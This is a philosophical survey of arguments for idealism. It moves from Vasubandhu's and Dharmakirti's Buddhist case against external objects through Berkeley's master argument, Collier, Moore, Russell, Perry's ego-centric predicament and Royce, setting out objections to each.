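Kellner and Taber defend the older view that Vasubandhu denied the existence of matter, and they support it by comparing the *Twenty Verses* with his earlier attack on the self. He opens that attack by saying that neither perception nor inference reveals a self. People perceive colours and sounds, and they can infer that they have senses. When an object is in front of two people, the light is good and both are paying attention, one may see it while the other, who is blind, does not. So seeing must have a further cause, the sense of sight. Vasubandhu says that nothing similar leads us to a self, and concludes that there is none. He then deals at length with evidence that other philosophers had offered. In both works, he goes through the sources of knowledge that he recognised:

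| Source of knowledge | Against the self | Against material objects |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody perceives a self | "I perceived this" is a later thought, which also occurs in dreams |
| Scripture | When the Buddha spoke of a "person", he meant only a series of bodily and mental events | The Buddha spoke of objects of the senses in order to teach that there is no self |
| Inference | Memory and action do not require a self | Orderly and shared experience does not require matter |

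Kellner and Taber find the principle behind both arguments in the opponent's speech about perception: "Whether something exists or not is ascertained on account of the pramāṇas" (the sources of knowledge). They take Vasubandhu to accept this, and to mean that anything that exists will be known through at least one source. This claim is much stronger than saying that believers in matter bear the burden of proof. It also gives Vasubandhu what Oetke thought was missing. If the claim is true, and material things cannot be known through any source, then there are no material things. Vasubandhu leaves readers to draw this conclusion.

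Vasubandhu's replies to later objections support this reading. One critic asks how a butcher can kill a sheep if there are no bodies. If Vasubandhu were suspending judgement, he could have replied that there may be bodies. Instead he says that an event in the butcher's mind interrupts the series of events that makes up the sheep's mind, and he recalls holy men who destroyed whole regions with angry thoughts. He also allows that one mind can cause an experience in another, so he does not object to outside causes in general, but he rejects material ones because he finds no evidence for them.

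Kellner and Taber's reading seems better than the alternatives, because it explains why the case against atoms is only one stage of the work and why Vasubandhu goes on to explain death without bodies. More speculatively, they explain his modest ending by the Yogacara belief that people could fully understand mere cognition only in a high state of meditation. Vasubandhu may therefore have preferred to show that the opposing view had no support rather than offer a direct proof of his own.

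The principle is less convincing than the reading. Vasubandhu gives no reason to think that we must have evidence of everything that exists, and a realist who thinks that matter might be hidden would not accept that claim. His opponents could also use this form of argument against him. Kumarila, a Hindu philosopher who wrote some two centuries later, went through the sources of knowledge in the same way, found that none of them supports the doctrine that cognition has no external object, and concluded that the doctrine is false. If neither side had any evidence, the principle would imply both that there is no matter and that this is false.

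### The limits that Indian logicians set

Other Indian writers had already noticed that people often fail to perceive things that exist. The *Caraka Samhita*, a medical work, contains a reply to materialists who denied rebirth because nobody perceives it. It lists eight reasons why we may fail to perceive something, including that it is too far away, too close or too fine, or that our senses are damaged.

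Philosophers of the Nyaya school, who specialised in logic, took account of this when they argued about sound. Some of their opponents believed that sound is eternal and that speaking only makes it audible. The Nyaya philosophers replied that a sound does not exist before someone utters it, because nobody hears it then and nothing is blocking it. Vatsyayana, who wrote a commentary on the school's founding text, allowed such arguments only if we would inevitably have found the missing thing had it existed.

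Dharmakirti, a Buddhist whom *On Proving Idealism* (Kellner 2016) dates between the mid-sixth and mid-seventh centuries, built this rule into his theory of inference. If I look at a bare floor in good light and see no pot, I may treat the pot as absent. But he rejected the argument that remote things do not exist because perception, inference and scripture all fail to reveal them. Scripture covers what people need to know for a particular purpose, so it leaves out many things that exist. And a remote thing, such as a fire behind a mountain, may exist without causing anyone to perceive it or leaving any effect from which we could infer it.

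Dharmakirti pointed out that I cannot argue from the fact that *nobody* has ever perceived a thing, because I know only about my own failure to perceive it and cannot check everyone else's. He concluded that lack of evidence for a remote thing leaves us in doubt about whether it exists. We should not treat the thing as existing without grounds, but this position is closer to Sober's razor of silence than to his razor of denial.

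Kellner and Taber suggest that Vasubandhu may have been the source of the argument that Dharmakirti rejected here. Dharmakirti also avoided the argument when he wrote about the self, although he agreed that there is none. He argued that anyone who believes in a self will be attached to it, and that this attachment prevents liberation from suffering.

How much of Vasubandhu's argument Dharmakirti's rule allows depends on what material things are supposed to be. Direct realists, such as Kumarila, believed that we see material tables themselves. If a material table is something we see directly, we would have to see it when we looked at it in good light. So if Vasubandhu can show that even then we see only an appearance in our own minds, he can conclude that there are no such tables. Direct realists will deny that we see only appearances.

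The Sautrantikas, a Buddhist school, believed that matter causes our experience but never appears in it. On their view, someone who looks at a table sees only a mental image, which the material table causes. Nobody would see the material table even if it existed, so by Dharmakirti's rule our failure to see it leaves us in doubt about whether it exists.

### Blue and the awareness of blue

Dharmakirti had another argument that sounds like a proof of idealism. He said that blue is not different from the awareness of blue, because we always apprehend the two together. Scholars call this by its Sanskrit name, the *sahopalambhaniyama* argument, which means roughly the argument from invariable co-apprehension. Taber, in *Philosophical Reflections on the sahopalambhaniyama Argument*, reconstructs it in three steps:

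1. Two things that we always apprehend together are not different.
2. We always apprehend an object together with our awareness of it.
3. So an object is not different from our awareness of it.

The Hindu philosopher Shankara objected that awareness goes on while its objects change, so the two must be different. Moore said much the same in 1903. A person who looks from a blue cloth to a green one is still aware, but no longer of blue. Taber replies that Dharmakirti was talking about the awareness *of blue*, which ends when the person looks away.

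Step 1 also seems to have counterexamples. People always see the stars of a constellation together, but the stars are different things. Taber therefore revises Step 1 to say that two things are not different if we *cannot* apprehend them apart. We can imagine seeing one star of a constellation without the others, but Taber thinks we cannot imagine being aware of blue without apprehending blue.

The other half of step 2, that nobody can apprehend blue without being aware of apprehending it, is more controversial. Dharmakirti thought that someone who did not notice their own seeing would not really be seeing anything. Kumarila disagreed, saying that we usually notice only the object, and that we see with our eyes without seeing our eyes. We can also remember experiencing something while forgetting what it was, which suggests that we can apprehend awareness apart from its object. Taber doesn't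 settle this debate but considers Dharmakirti's view defensible, since many philosophers, including Jean-Paul Sartre, have thought that all consciousness involves some awareness of itself.

Shankara's best objection is to step 1. We apprehend objects *by means of* awareness, so we never apprehend an object without it, but the two may still exist apart. Taber compares this with seeing a chair by lamplight. We see the light whenever we see the chair, and could not see the chair in the dark, but the chair is not made of light and does not vanish when someone turns off the lamp.

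Taber regards this as the most serious objection to the argument. In reply, he imagines a defender of Dharmakirti asking how awareness, which does not seem to be in space, could make a physical thing appear to anyone. Realists owe an answer, but if they have none, this shows only that they cannot explain how awareness and physical things are related, not that there are no physical things. Taber calls the argument strong and hard to refute, though not conclusive.

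Even if all three steps are correct, the argument may not rule out external objects. The word "blue" can mean the colour as it appears to me or a blue thing that causes the experience. Dharmakirti said that his conclusion would hold even if there were an external object, so he seems to have meant the colour as it appears. A Sautrantika could agree that this colour is part of the experience and still believe in a hidden material cause. The argument refutes only those who say that we perceive material things directly. Dunne (2001), in *Yogacara idealism*, likewise says that the argument was necessary but not sufficient for Dharmakirti to show that external objects are impossible.

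Taber describes two ways of getting from this argument to idealism. One is to add that if we have no reason to believe in external objects, it is reasonable to assume that there are none. He says that this would let us presume their absence, but not assert it. The other is to use the argument only against direct realists. They do not claim to infer material things, so once they accept that they perceive only appearances, they have no material things left to believe in. But they could then become Sautrantikas and infer the material things they used to think they saw.

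Dharmakirti does seem to have been an idealist in the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says his final position was Yogacara idealism, although he wrote most of his philosophy as if he believed in external objects. His argument about blue fits this practice, since it appealed to both sides.

### Inferring a hidden cause

The Sautrantikas' reason for believing in matter resembles Vasubandhu's reason for believing in the senses. Even when my eyes are open, the light is good and I am paying attention, I sometimes see blue and sometimes don't. So there must be a further cause that is sometimes present and sometimes absent, which the Sautrantikas say is an external object.

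Dharmakirti admitted that we could infer an external object in this way if nothing else could explain the experience, but he thought the experience immediately before it could explain it. Yogacara Buddhists believed that past deeds and experiences leave traces in the mind, which later ripen into new experiences. A person would then see blue at one moment and not at another because a trace had ripened in between.

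But nobody perceives these traces before they ripen. So the idealist replaces a hidden material cause with a hidden mental one, and cannot reject matter just because it is hidden. The idealist may still have the better explanation, since both sides believed in the traces and only the realists added matter. A modern realist who does not believe in karma has no reason to grant this advantage.

Two Hindu philosophers from Kashmir, Utpaladeva and Abhinavagupta, argued that we have no basis for inferring that matter exists. They wrote in the tenth and early eleventh centuries and worshipped Shiva. *Otherness in the Pratyabhijñā Philosophy* describes their main aim as establishing that nothing exists outside consciousness. They believed that all individual minds are limited forms of one absolute mind, but they took many of their arguments from Buddhists. In a passage that Taber cites, Abhinavagupta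 says that we cannot establish that external objects cause anything, because we never perceive them. We know that smoke comes from fire because we have seen fires produce it, but nobody has ever seen an external object, as opposed to an appearance, produce an experience.

Abhinavagupta's standard for inferring causes is very strict. Nobody perceives the sense of sight either, yet Vasubandhu thought we could infer it from the difference between people who see and those who do not. Anyone who accepts Abhinavagupta's standard must also give up inferring hidden traces in the mind, so a Yogacara Buddhist cannot easily use this standard against the Sautrantikas.

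### The Shaiva claim that doubt is already denial

Modern scholars distinguish between epistemic and metaphysical idealism in Buddhism. Epistemic idealism is the view that we cannot decide whether there are objects outside consciousness, because we have no access to them, while metaphysical idealism is the view that there are none. Ratié (2014), in *On the Distinction Between Epistemic and Metaphysical Buddhist Idealisms*, shows that some Indian authors also drew this distinction, including Manorathanandin, who wrote a commentary on Dharmakirti.

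Ratié reports that Utpaladeva and Abhinavagupta thought the epistemic version already involved denying the external world. In a passage Taber quotes, Ratié says they held that showing there is no argument for external objects "constitutes" an argument against such objects. If they were right, anyone who accepted the epistemic version could not consistently stay neutral between realism and denial.

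Taber agrees with Kellner that Dharmakirti could not have formally inferred that there are no external objects from the premise that nobody apprehends them, because this would break his own rule about remote things. But Taber adds that Dharmakirti came as close to denying external objects as he could. For example, Dharmakirti asked what source of knowledge there is for an external object if the blue we see belongs to the cognition. Taber thinks most readers would have taken this to mean that there is no such object.

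Utpaladeva and Abhinavagupta may therefore be right about how people understood the Buddhist argument, but that does not justify the step from doubt to denial. The Sautrantikas' external object would never appear to us even if it existed, so its not appearing is no evidence either way. To justify the denial, the two philosophers would need to show that nothing can exist without appearing to some consciousness, and a Sautrantika has no reason to grant that.

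## Does being known only through experience make things mental?

To turn doubt about external objects into denial, Utpaladeva and Abhinavagupta would have had to show that nothing can exist without appearing to some consciousness. Berkeley thought he could show this in a few lines. He asked his readers to try to think of something existing outside every mind, and predicted that they would fail. Later idealists argued more generally that we encounter things only in experience, so things must belong to experience. These arguments start from the undisputed fact that we cannot think about a thing without thinking about it, or find one without being aware of it.

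### The unconceived tree

In section 23 of Berkeley's *Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, an objector says that nothing is easier than to imagine trees in a park with nobody there to perceive them. Berkeley replies that the objector is thinking of the trees all the while. To succeed, the objector would have to conceive of trees that nobody is conceiving of, which is "a manifest repugnancy", or contradiction. Philosophers now call this the master argument, a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to George Berkeley* traces to a 1974 article by André Gallois. We can set it out as follows:

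1. Suppose someone conceives of a tree that exists unconceived.
2. Then someone is conceiving of that tree.
3. So the tree is both conceived and unconceived, which is a contradiction.
4. So nobody can conceive of a tree existing unconceived.
5. What nobody can conceive of is impossible.
6. So no tree can exist unconceived.

Most critics reject step 3. The person in step 1 thinks of the tree *as* unconceived, and it does not follow that the tree *is* unconceived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* adopts George Pitcher's diagnosis that Berkeley confuses the thing we conceive of with the thought we use to conceive of it. We need a thought to imagine a lonely tree, but the thought is not part of the scene. Similarly, a film can show a deserted beach even though a camera operator had to stand there to film it.

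The mistake is easier to see in symbols. Let Cx mean "someone conceives of x" and Ex mean "x exists". It is a necessary truth that whatever someone conceives of, someone conceives of:

□∀x(Cx → Cx)

But Berkeley needs the claim that whatever someone conceives of could not have existed without someone conceiving of it:

∀x(Cx → □(Ex → Cx))

The second claim does not follow from the first. Similarly, it is necessary that all married people are married, but most of them could have stayed single.

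Arthur Prior, a logician, found a different mistake. I can think that there are trees nobody ever thinks of without having any particular tree in mind, and I may well be right. But I cannot pick out a particular tree and correctly think that nobody ever thinks of it. Kearns (2021) explains in *The Bishop's Church* that Prior believed Berkeley had ruled out the second thought and mistaken this for ruling out the first. Wreen, in *Berkeley's Master Argument*, similarly says that Berkeley has proved only that nobody can give an example of something nobody ever gives an example of.

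Wreen also applies the argument to numbers. There are infinitely many whole numbers, and human beings will only ever think of finitely many of them. But by Berkeley's reasoning, nobody can conceive of an unconceived number, so no unconceived numbers exist. Berkeley might answer that God thinks of all of them. That answer would not help with another version of the argument, in which I try to conceive of something that *I* am not thinking of *now*. By Berkeley's reasoning I cannot, so I must conclude that nothing exists except what I am thinking of now, which Berkeley did not believe.

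Step 5 is also doubtful, since Berkeley agreed with Locke that having no idea of a thing does not rule out its existence. He needs a contradiction in the trees themselves, but the contradiction in step 3 comes from somebody's attempt to think about a tree.

### A valid version

Kearns offers a version of the argument that avoids these slips. He adds the premise that if something we can perceive has a feature that minds can grasp, some possible mind could correctly think that the thing has that feature. Suppose there is a tree that nobody conceives of. By the new premise, someone could correctly think, about that tree, that nobody conceives of it. But that person would be conceiving of it, so the thought would be false. So if the premise is true, there are no unconceived trees.

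This argument is valid, but a realist has good reason to reject the premise. Writing "nobody has ever written about this pebble" makes the sentence false, but there are still plenty of pebbles that nobody has written about. Kearns finds little direct evidence that Berkeley held the premise, and attributes it to him mainly because it makes the argument rigorous.

Even a sound version would show only that somebody conceives of every tree, which is less than Berkeley wanted. Many realists already believe this because they think God knows about every tree, but they also think God made trees out of matter. To conclude that trees are mental, Berkeley has to add that whatever we conceive is in the mind. In the *Three Dialogues*, Hylas grants Philonous this "without question".

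### Do we think only of ideas?

The best defence of Berkeley is that he had already argued for this addition. In section 4 of the *Principles*, he argues that houses and mountains are things we perceive, that we perceive only our own ideas, and that houses and mountains are therefore ideas. If he is right, a person who imagines a tree is imagining a collection of ideas, and an idea cannot exist without a mind, just as a headache cannot exist without someone who feels it.

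The standard answer from realists such as Locke was that we perceive ideas directly and trees indirectly, through ideas that represent them, much as we see a distant city in a photograph. Berkeley assumed that an idea could represent a tree only by resembling it, and replied that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea".

The Stanford Encyclopedia traces Berkeley's reason to his early notebooks, where he wrote that nobody can call two things alike or unlike before comparing them. Since the mind can compare only its own ideas, nobody is in a position to say that an idea resembles something outside the mind. But this would show only that we cannot tell whether our ideas resemble external things, and they may still resemble them. Similarly, if I have a photograph of a stranger I will never meet, I cannot check whether it is a good likeness, but it may be one.

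Berkeley also gave a more direct reason, asking whether it makes sense to say that a colour is like something invisible. This is persuasive for colours but less so for structure, since a musical score resembles a performance in the order of its notes without sounding like anything. Berkeley himself did not think that all thought depends on resemblance. He held that no idea can resemble a mind, because ideas are passive and minds are active, yet he said we understand words such as "mind" and "will". A realist may therefore ask why we cannot understand "matter" without an idea that resembles it.

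Some commentators give the tree argument a subtler reading, on which we cannot represent a thing as unconceived because we have never experienced anything as unconceived. This reading avoids the obvious fallacy, but it assumes that we can think only with materials taken from experience. Even if that is right, those materials may be enough. We know what it is for someone to think of a tree, and we understand the word "not", so we may be able to combine the two to represent a tree that no one is thinking of.

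If the defence succeeds, the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that we perceive only ideas, and the tree example adds very little. Kearns finds this puzzling, because Berkeley said he was "content to put the whole upon this issue".

Berkeley saw the difference between a limit on knowledge and a denial. Philosophers of his time argued that heat is not in the water, because the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other. In section 14 he argued that the same reasoning applies to shape, since an object's shape looks different from different places. But in section 15 he admitted that such reasoning does not so much prove that external objects lack shape or colour as that our senses do not tell us which shape or colour is the true one. He based the denial itself on his earlier claim that shapes and colours are ideas, which cannot exist outside a mind.

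### Collier's two moons

Arthur Collier, an English clergyman, published another denial of the external world in 1713, the same year as Berkeley's *Three Dialogues*. In the first part of his *Clavis Universalis* he argued from the likeness between our experiences of real and unreal things. If you press one eye with a finger while looking at the moon, you see two moons. Both seem to be outside you, but at least one is not, so something can look external without being external. Collier also thought that a centaur we imagine and a horse we see differ only in how vivid they are. Everyone agrees that the centaur depends on the mind of the person imagining it. If the horse we see is the same kind of thing, it depends on a mind too.

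The example of the moons does show that something can look external without being external. But Collier also infers that because two experiences are alike, their objects must be alike, and this inference is weak. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin later observed that a piece of soap may look just like a lemon, although the two are very different things. Collier might answer that the soap is really there, while nothing in the sky corresponds to the second moon. Something round and bright appears, he could say, and if it is not in the sky, it must be in the mind. Many philosophers have found this convincing, and have gone on to say that we are directly aware of something mental in ordinary sight too. Their opponents, called disjunctivists, reply that seeing the moon and merely seeming to see one can be different kinds of experience even when we cannot tell them apart.

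If Collier is right in this dispute, the moon that appears to us is mental. There may still be another moon that causes the appearance, as the Sautrantikas would have said. Collier's argument from likeness does not rule this out. In the second part of his book, he uses a different kind of argument, that an external world is impossible because the idea of it leads to contradictions.

### Awareness and its object

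Moore's point about blue and green, which resembles Shankara's, was part of a wider criticism of idealists in *The Refutation of Idealism*. If awareness is one thing and blue is another, then saying that blue exists is different from saying that awareness of blue exists. An idealist therefore needs an argument for the claim that blue cannot exist without awareness of it. Moore thought that people miss the distinction because awareness seems transparent. When we try to attend to our awareness of blue, we seem to find only the blue.

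The distinction does not prove that blue *can* exist without awareness. C. J. Ducasse, a French-born American philosopher, suggested that blue is related to sensing as a waltz is related to dancing. Waltzing is not identical to dancing, since people also dance tangos, but there are no waltzes without dancing. Blue could likewise be a way of sensing. Moore was eventually inclined to agree that the blue we sense cannot exist unsensed. He had already called the paper very confused when he reprinted it in *Philosophical Studies* (Moore 1922). His main criticism still stands despite this change of mind, because he had set out to show that idealists lacked an argument. He did not try to prove that anything external exists until 1939, when he held up his hands.

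Russell drew a similar distinction between two senses of "in the mind" in the fourth chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*. If I bear a friend in mind, a thought of the friend is in my mind, but the friend is not. Someone who says that an errand went clean out of their mind does not mean that the errand itself was ever there. So if I know a tree, Berkeley may conclude that a thought of the tree is in my mind, but not that the tree is.

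Russell thought the word "idea" had hidden this ambiguity, since it can mean either the act of being aware, which is certainly mental, or the thing we are aware of. People agree that ideas are in the mind because they are thinking of the act, and then apply the conclusion to the thing. Hylas granted this step without question.

Russell agreed with Berkeley that the colour I see when I look at a table depends on my eyes, the light and where I stand, and that it would not exist if nobody were looking. But he denied that this makes the colour mental, because it shows only that the colour depends on a relation between the table and my sense organs. He added that the main characteristic of a mind is its power to be acquainted with things other than itself. An idealist need not accept this description, which comes close to assuming that Berkeley is wrong. But Russell's objection does not depend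 on the description, because it requires only that "I am aware of it" and "it is part of my mind" mean different things.

### Perry's ego-centric predicament

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry gave the undisputed fact behind these arguments a name. In a paper of 1910 he called it the "ego-centric predicament", and he restated his case in Perry's *Present Philosophical Tendencies* (1912). Suppose we want to find out whether a tulip depends on someone's being aware of it. To find out whether it depends on light, a gardener can put one tulip in the dark and compare it with another in the sun. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference. Here the thing to remove is the person who is aware of the tulip, and Perry considers several ways of trying:

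- We can search for a tulip that nobody is aware of, but in finding it we become aware of it.
- We can compare a tulip before and after another person notices it, but we must know about it ourselves both times.
- We can set awareness aside in thought and consider what remains, but considering it is another way of being aware of it.
- We can close our eyes and stop thinking, but then we cannot observe what happens to the tulip.

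That leaves what Mill called the method of agreement, which looks for something that all the observed cases share. Every tulip anyone has examined was one that someone was aware of. Perry says this kind of evidence is worthless when the conditions of observation guarantee the result, as they did with Eddington's net. A person who understands only English will find that everyone they understand speaks English, but should not conclude that no other language is intelligible. Someone who discovers they have been wearing blue glasses should stop treating the blueness they have seen as evidence about the colour of things.

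Perry concludes that the predicament "proves nothing at all" about whether things depend on awareness. Idealists can use it to say that all known things are known, which is trivial, or that all things are known, which does not follow. Realists can't use it either, because they can't point to a tulip that nobody knows. Russell agreed with Perry. *Perry, the 'Ego-Centric Predicament', and the Rise of Analytic Philosophy* quotes him calling the idealist's inference "a foolish fallacy". He said the same inference would prove that he must be acquainted with everybody called Smith.

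Perry and five colleagues, who called themselves the New Realists, raised a further difficulty for idealists in *The New Realism* (Holt, Marvin and colleagues, 1912). They stressed that the predicament is *ego*-centric. I cannot find a thing of which I am unaware, whether it is my neighbour's body or my neighbour's mind. If the predicament shows that the body is only an idea of mine, it shows the same about the mind. Berkeley avoided this result by saying that we have "notions" of other minds and not ideas of them, but the New Realists thought he had merely changed the word.

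Perry also accused idealists of defining things by whatever they happen to notice first. Someone might first hear of Columbus as the man the Columbia River was named after, but that is not what made him Columbus. Philosophers who study knowledge naturally meet a tulip first as an object of knowledge, so they call it an "idea" and then conclude that it could not be anything else. Perry compared the tulip to a citizen who becomes President. The citizen and the President are the same person, but that person could have been a citizen without being President, and not every citizen is President.

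This comparison is useful because it does not require a second tulip behind the one we see. The New Realists thought that we perceive external things themselves, so they did not need to say that our ideas resemble those things. But they had to explain illusions such as Collier's second moon, and they devoted much of their book to this.

### What the predicament leaves open

Several of Perry's contemporaries thought the predicament caused trouble for realists too. According to Neuber, James Bissett Pratt called it "somewhat of a boomerang", because it puts the realist's own independent thing out of reach. John Dewey argued that if everything we could ever discuss stands in the relation of being known, realists and idealists have nothing intelligible to disagree about. Perry replied that realists do not argue from the predicament but only deny that anyone can.

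Arthur Lovejoy made the best of these criticisms. He said that the predicament tends to show that realism is "problematical", though not that it is false, because nobody can prove directly that things exist independently of awareness by producing one that no one is aware of. Lovejoy is right about direct proof, and his conclusion supports scepticism rather than idealism. Realists can still argue indirectly, as Russell did with the cat, that unobserved things best explain what we observe, and the predicament does not help us choose between that explanation and Berkeley's.

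### Royce on independence and error

Josiah Royce, who had taught Perry at Harvard, had a different objection to realism. He argued in *The World and the Individual* that realists make objects so independent of our ideas that no idea could be about them. Hudgins (1999), in *Royce and Perry on Realism and Idealism*, analyses the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. According to realism, an object need not change or vanish when my idea of it does, and the idea need not change or vanish when the object does.
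2. So nothing in the nature of either connects them. If one causes the other, or the idea describes the object truly, that is a third fact.
3. The third fact is in turn independent of both the idea and the object, so it cannot connect them either.
4. So if realism is true, no idea is ever about an object.

Royce concluded that a consistent realist's world is "the realm of absolutely nothing". If he was right, realists could not state their own view, which is about independent objects. His argument would count directly against realism, whereas the predicament could at most show that realism is hard to prove.

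Step 3 is the weak point. William Pepperell Montague, another of Royce's students and also a New Realist, complained that Royce's interpretation of independence was far too extreme. Perry likewise insisted that independent things can be related. A stone and a window can each exist without the other, but the stone can still break the window. A realist can say that a tree and my thought of it are independent in this sense, even though the tree causes the thought.

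Royce also asked how anyone can be mistaken about an independent object. If John has a false opinion of Thomas, his thought must be about the real Thomas and yet fail to match him. But John has only his own idea of Thomas before his mind, and he is not wrong about that idea. Royce answered that John's thought and the real Thomas both belong to a larger mind, which can compare them. He took the existence of error to show that such a mind exists and includes everything.

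Royce raised a serious question, because a thought does not pick out its object just by matching it. But his answer is not the only one. John may be thinking about Thomas because he met Thomas at dinner, even if nearly everything he now believes about Thomas is wrong. Putnam's account of how words refer also relies on such causes. Philosophers still disagree about which causes matter and why, but as long as a causal explanation is possible, Royce cannot deduce an all-inclusive mind from the fact that people make mistakes. Hudgins does not say who is right, but judges Perry's position consistent enough that Royce's objections do not have the effect Royce claimed.

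### Matter that we could not know

Russell's chapter also discusses an argument that passes openly from what we can know to what exists. He says that people often treat its first step as a truism:

1. We cannot know that anything exists which we do not know.
2. So if matter is something with which we could never be acquainted, we cannot know that it exists.
3. What we cannot know to exist can have no importance for us.
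4. What can have no importance for us is not real.
5. So matter, unless it consists of minds or ideas, is not real.

Russell replies that step 1 uses "know" in two senses, knowing truths (*savoir* in French) and being acquainted with things (*connaître*). Russell was not acquainted with the Emperor of China, but he knew that there was one. Other people had met the Emperor, but Russell thought that we can also know of things that nobody is acquainted with. If we know that a forest contains trees and that no two are the same age, we know that one of them is the oldest, even if nobody has ever entered the forest. Russell called this knowledge by description. It depends on general principles for inferring one thing from another, and a sceptic may doubt that we have any that let us infer that matter exists.

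The argument would still fail at step 4, which Russell saw no reason to accept. A distant pebble can exist even if it makes no difference to anyone. He also rejected step 3. People wonder whether matter exists, so it is important to them at least because it satisfies or frustrates their curiosity, even if they can never find out.

### Stove's worst argument

The Australian philosopher David Stove later attacked the whole family of arguments. In *The Plato Cult* (1991) he reduced Berkeley's tree argument to one he called "the Gem", which says that you cannot have trees-outside-the-mind in mind without having them in mind, and so cannot have trees-outside-the-mind in mind at all. He found the same pattern in later philosophers who argued that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only through our own concepts, and therefore cannot know them as they are in themselves. His colleague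 Alan Olding parodied the argument as "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see". Stove had run a competition in 1985 to find the worst argument in the world, and he awarded the prize to this one.

Stove objects that a trivial premise cannot support such a surprising conclusion, and he is right about the arguments as he states them. Even if the later version were sound, it would show only that we do not know what things in themselves are like, and they might still exist.

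A defender of the idealists can reply that Stove has left out their other premises. In the *Dialogues*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, the tree appears only after Hylas has accepted that we directly perceive only ideas. Kant also supported his view of things in themselves with long arguments about space and time. These premises may be false, but they are not trivial, and a critic has to answer them separately. Stove thought this kind of reconstruction was too charitable. Berkeley's text gives Stove some support, since Berkeley writes in section 22 of the *Principles* that one can demonstrate the point "in a line or two" to anyone capable of the least reflection.

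## If realism leads to scepticism, should realism be given up?

Berkeley had another reason for denying that tables exist outside all minds. He thought that people who place them there can never know that there are any tables, and that this counts against their view. His argument runs as follows:

1. If tables existed independently of all minds, nobody could know that there are tables.
2. People do know that there are tables.
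3. So tables do not exist independently of all minds.

The argument is valid, and it does not infer that something is absent because nobody knows about it. Sceptics who think of tables as external things accept step 1 and conclude that nobody knows whether there are any tables. Idealists also accept step 1, but they are sure that people know about tables, so they conclude that tables must be things people can know about. So their denial depends on rejecting the sceptic's conclusion. Most realists accept step 2 and reject step 1.

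Even if both premises are true, the conclusion covers only tables and other things that people know about. There might still be something outside all minds that nobody knows about. An idealist who wants to deny that needs a further argument.

### Berkeley's quarrel with Locke

In section 18 of *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge*, Berkeley argues that neither the senses nor reason can give us knowledge of external bodies. Through the senses we know only our own sensations. To know of bodies by reason, we would have to infer them from these sensations, but dreams show that we can have sensations without matching bodies, and even believers in matter admit that there is no necessary connection between the two. Berkeley concludes in section 20 that if there are external bodies, "it is impossible we should ever come to know it". In section 86 he calls the belief that things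 exist outside the mind as well as in it "the very root of Scepticism", because nobody can compare what they perceive with something they do not perceive.

A sceptic could have written all of this. Berkeley disagrees with the sceptic in section 88, where he says that he can no more doubt the existence of things he actually perceives than his own. On his view, for a table to exist is just for some mind to perceive it, so anyone who sees a table knows that it exists.

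Berkeley was writing partly against Locke's view that shapes, colours and other qualities belong to an underlying substance of which we have no clear idea. Locke compared people who talk about substance to an Indian who said that the world rests on an elephant, and the elephant on a tortoise. Asked what the tortoise rests on, he answered "something, he knew not what".

*Locke on Substance in General* describes a reading of Locke on which nobody could learn what substance is. We learn what a thing is by learning its properties, but substance is what *has* the properties, and it has no nature for us to learn. Berkeley thought that this left the word "substance" without a meaning. He complained that substance does not support qualities as pillars support a building, and that nobody had explained in what other sense it supports them. If someone defines matter as an unknown something that is neither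 mind nor idea, has no size and does nothing, Berkeley replies that they are using "matter" as other people use "nothing".

His further argument against things that nobody knows about concerns meaning, and it works best against a definition of matter made up of negatives. A realist who says that matter is whatever non-mental thing causes our experiences has given the word some meaning.

Locke did not think of himself as a sceptic about bodies. As Nagel explains in *Sensitive knowledge*, he used the term "sensitive knowledge" for our knowledge that particular external things exist while we are perceiving them. He ranked it below intuition, by which we know that white is not black, and below proof, but above mere probability. He accepted that having an idea of something does not prove that the thing exists, just as a picture of a man does not prove that the man exists. But he thought that *receiving*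 an idea through the senses is different from merely having one, and lets us know that something outside us is causing it.

Locke also defined knowledge as perceiving how our ideas agree or disagree, which makes it hard to see how knowledge could reach beyond ideas. Samuel Rickless concludes that what Locke called sensitive knowledge is only highly probable judgement. Nagel points out that Locke sometimes describes it as certain, and that many sceptics would also dispute that it is probable. Berkeley avoids this difficulty by holding that the table we know about is itself made of ideas.

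### Conditions that only mental things can meet

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on idealism sorts arguments for idealism into two groups. In a metaphysical argument, the idealist sets a condition for existence and claims that only minds, or things that depend on them, meet it. In an epistemological argument, the idealist sets a condition for knowledge and claims that only mental objects meet it. The British idealists F. H. Bradley and J. M. E. McTaggart gave metaphysical arguments, Royce and Brand Blanshard gave epistemological ones, and Berkeley gave both.

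According to the entry, the condition on knowledge is usually that a thought and its object have matching structures, and that they match necessarily, not by luck. The idealist adds that they could match necessarily only if the object were mental too. A philosopher can refuse to take this step, as Rudolf Carnap, W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson did. They accepted that we always know things from some point of view, but held that the question of whether our point of view corresponds to an independent reality is meaningless, or at least can't be settled on theoretical grounds.

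In 1892 Royce distinguished epistemological idealism, a theory of knowledge, from metaphysical idealism, a theory of the real world, but he thought the first needs the second. Realists and idealists both have to explain how a person's thought gets beyond that person's own mind. Royce believed only metaphysical idealists can, and his account of error was meant to show how. If John's opinion of Thomas and the real Thomas both belong to one larger mind, John's thought does not have to reach anything outside mind altogether.

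This may explain how John can think about Thomas, but it does not help him learn whether his opinion is true, because John is not aware of everything in the larger mind. To find out whether Thomas is honest, he still has to watch what Thomas does and draw conclusions, as he would if realism were true.

In *Being Known* (1999), Christopher Peacocke makes a more general demand, which he calls the Integration Challenge. For any subject, our account of what makes claims about it true should fit our account of how we know them. Arithmetic is a standard example, because if numbers are outside space and time and never affect anything, it is unclear how mathematicians could know about them. We could respond by changing our view of what numbers are, how people know about them, or both. Someone who finds no acceptable combination might conclude that we know less than we thought.

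Peacocke's demand therefore does not favour idealism by itself. A realist can meet it with a better theory of perception, and an idealist has to show that no such theory succeeds. In *The Primacy of Metaphysics* (2019), Peacocke also denies that we can explain what exists in some area by first explaining how we think about it.

### Does realism make knowledge impossible?

Miller (2024), in *An Argument for Idealism*, defends step 1 with reasoning from Plotinus. If idealism is false, there is a gap between the knower and the thing known, so the knower may be mistaken and therefore has no certain knowledge. Miller adds that without certain knowledge, we could not tell closer approximations to it from more distant ones.

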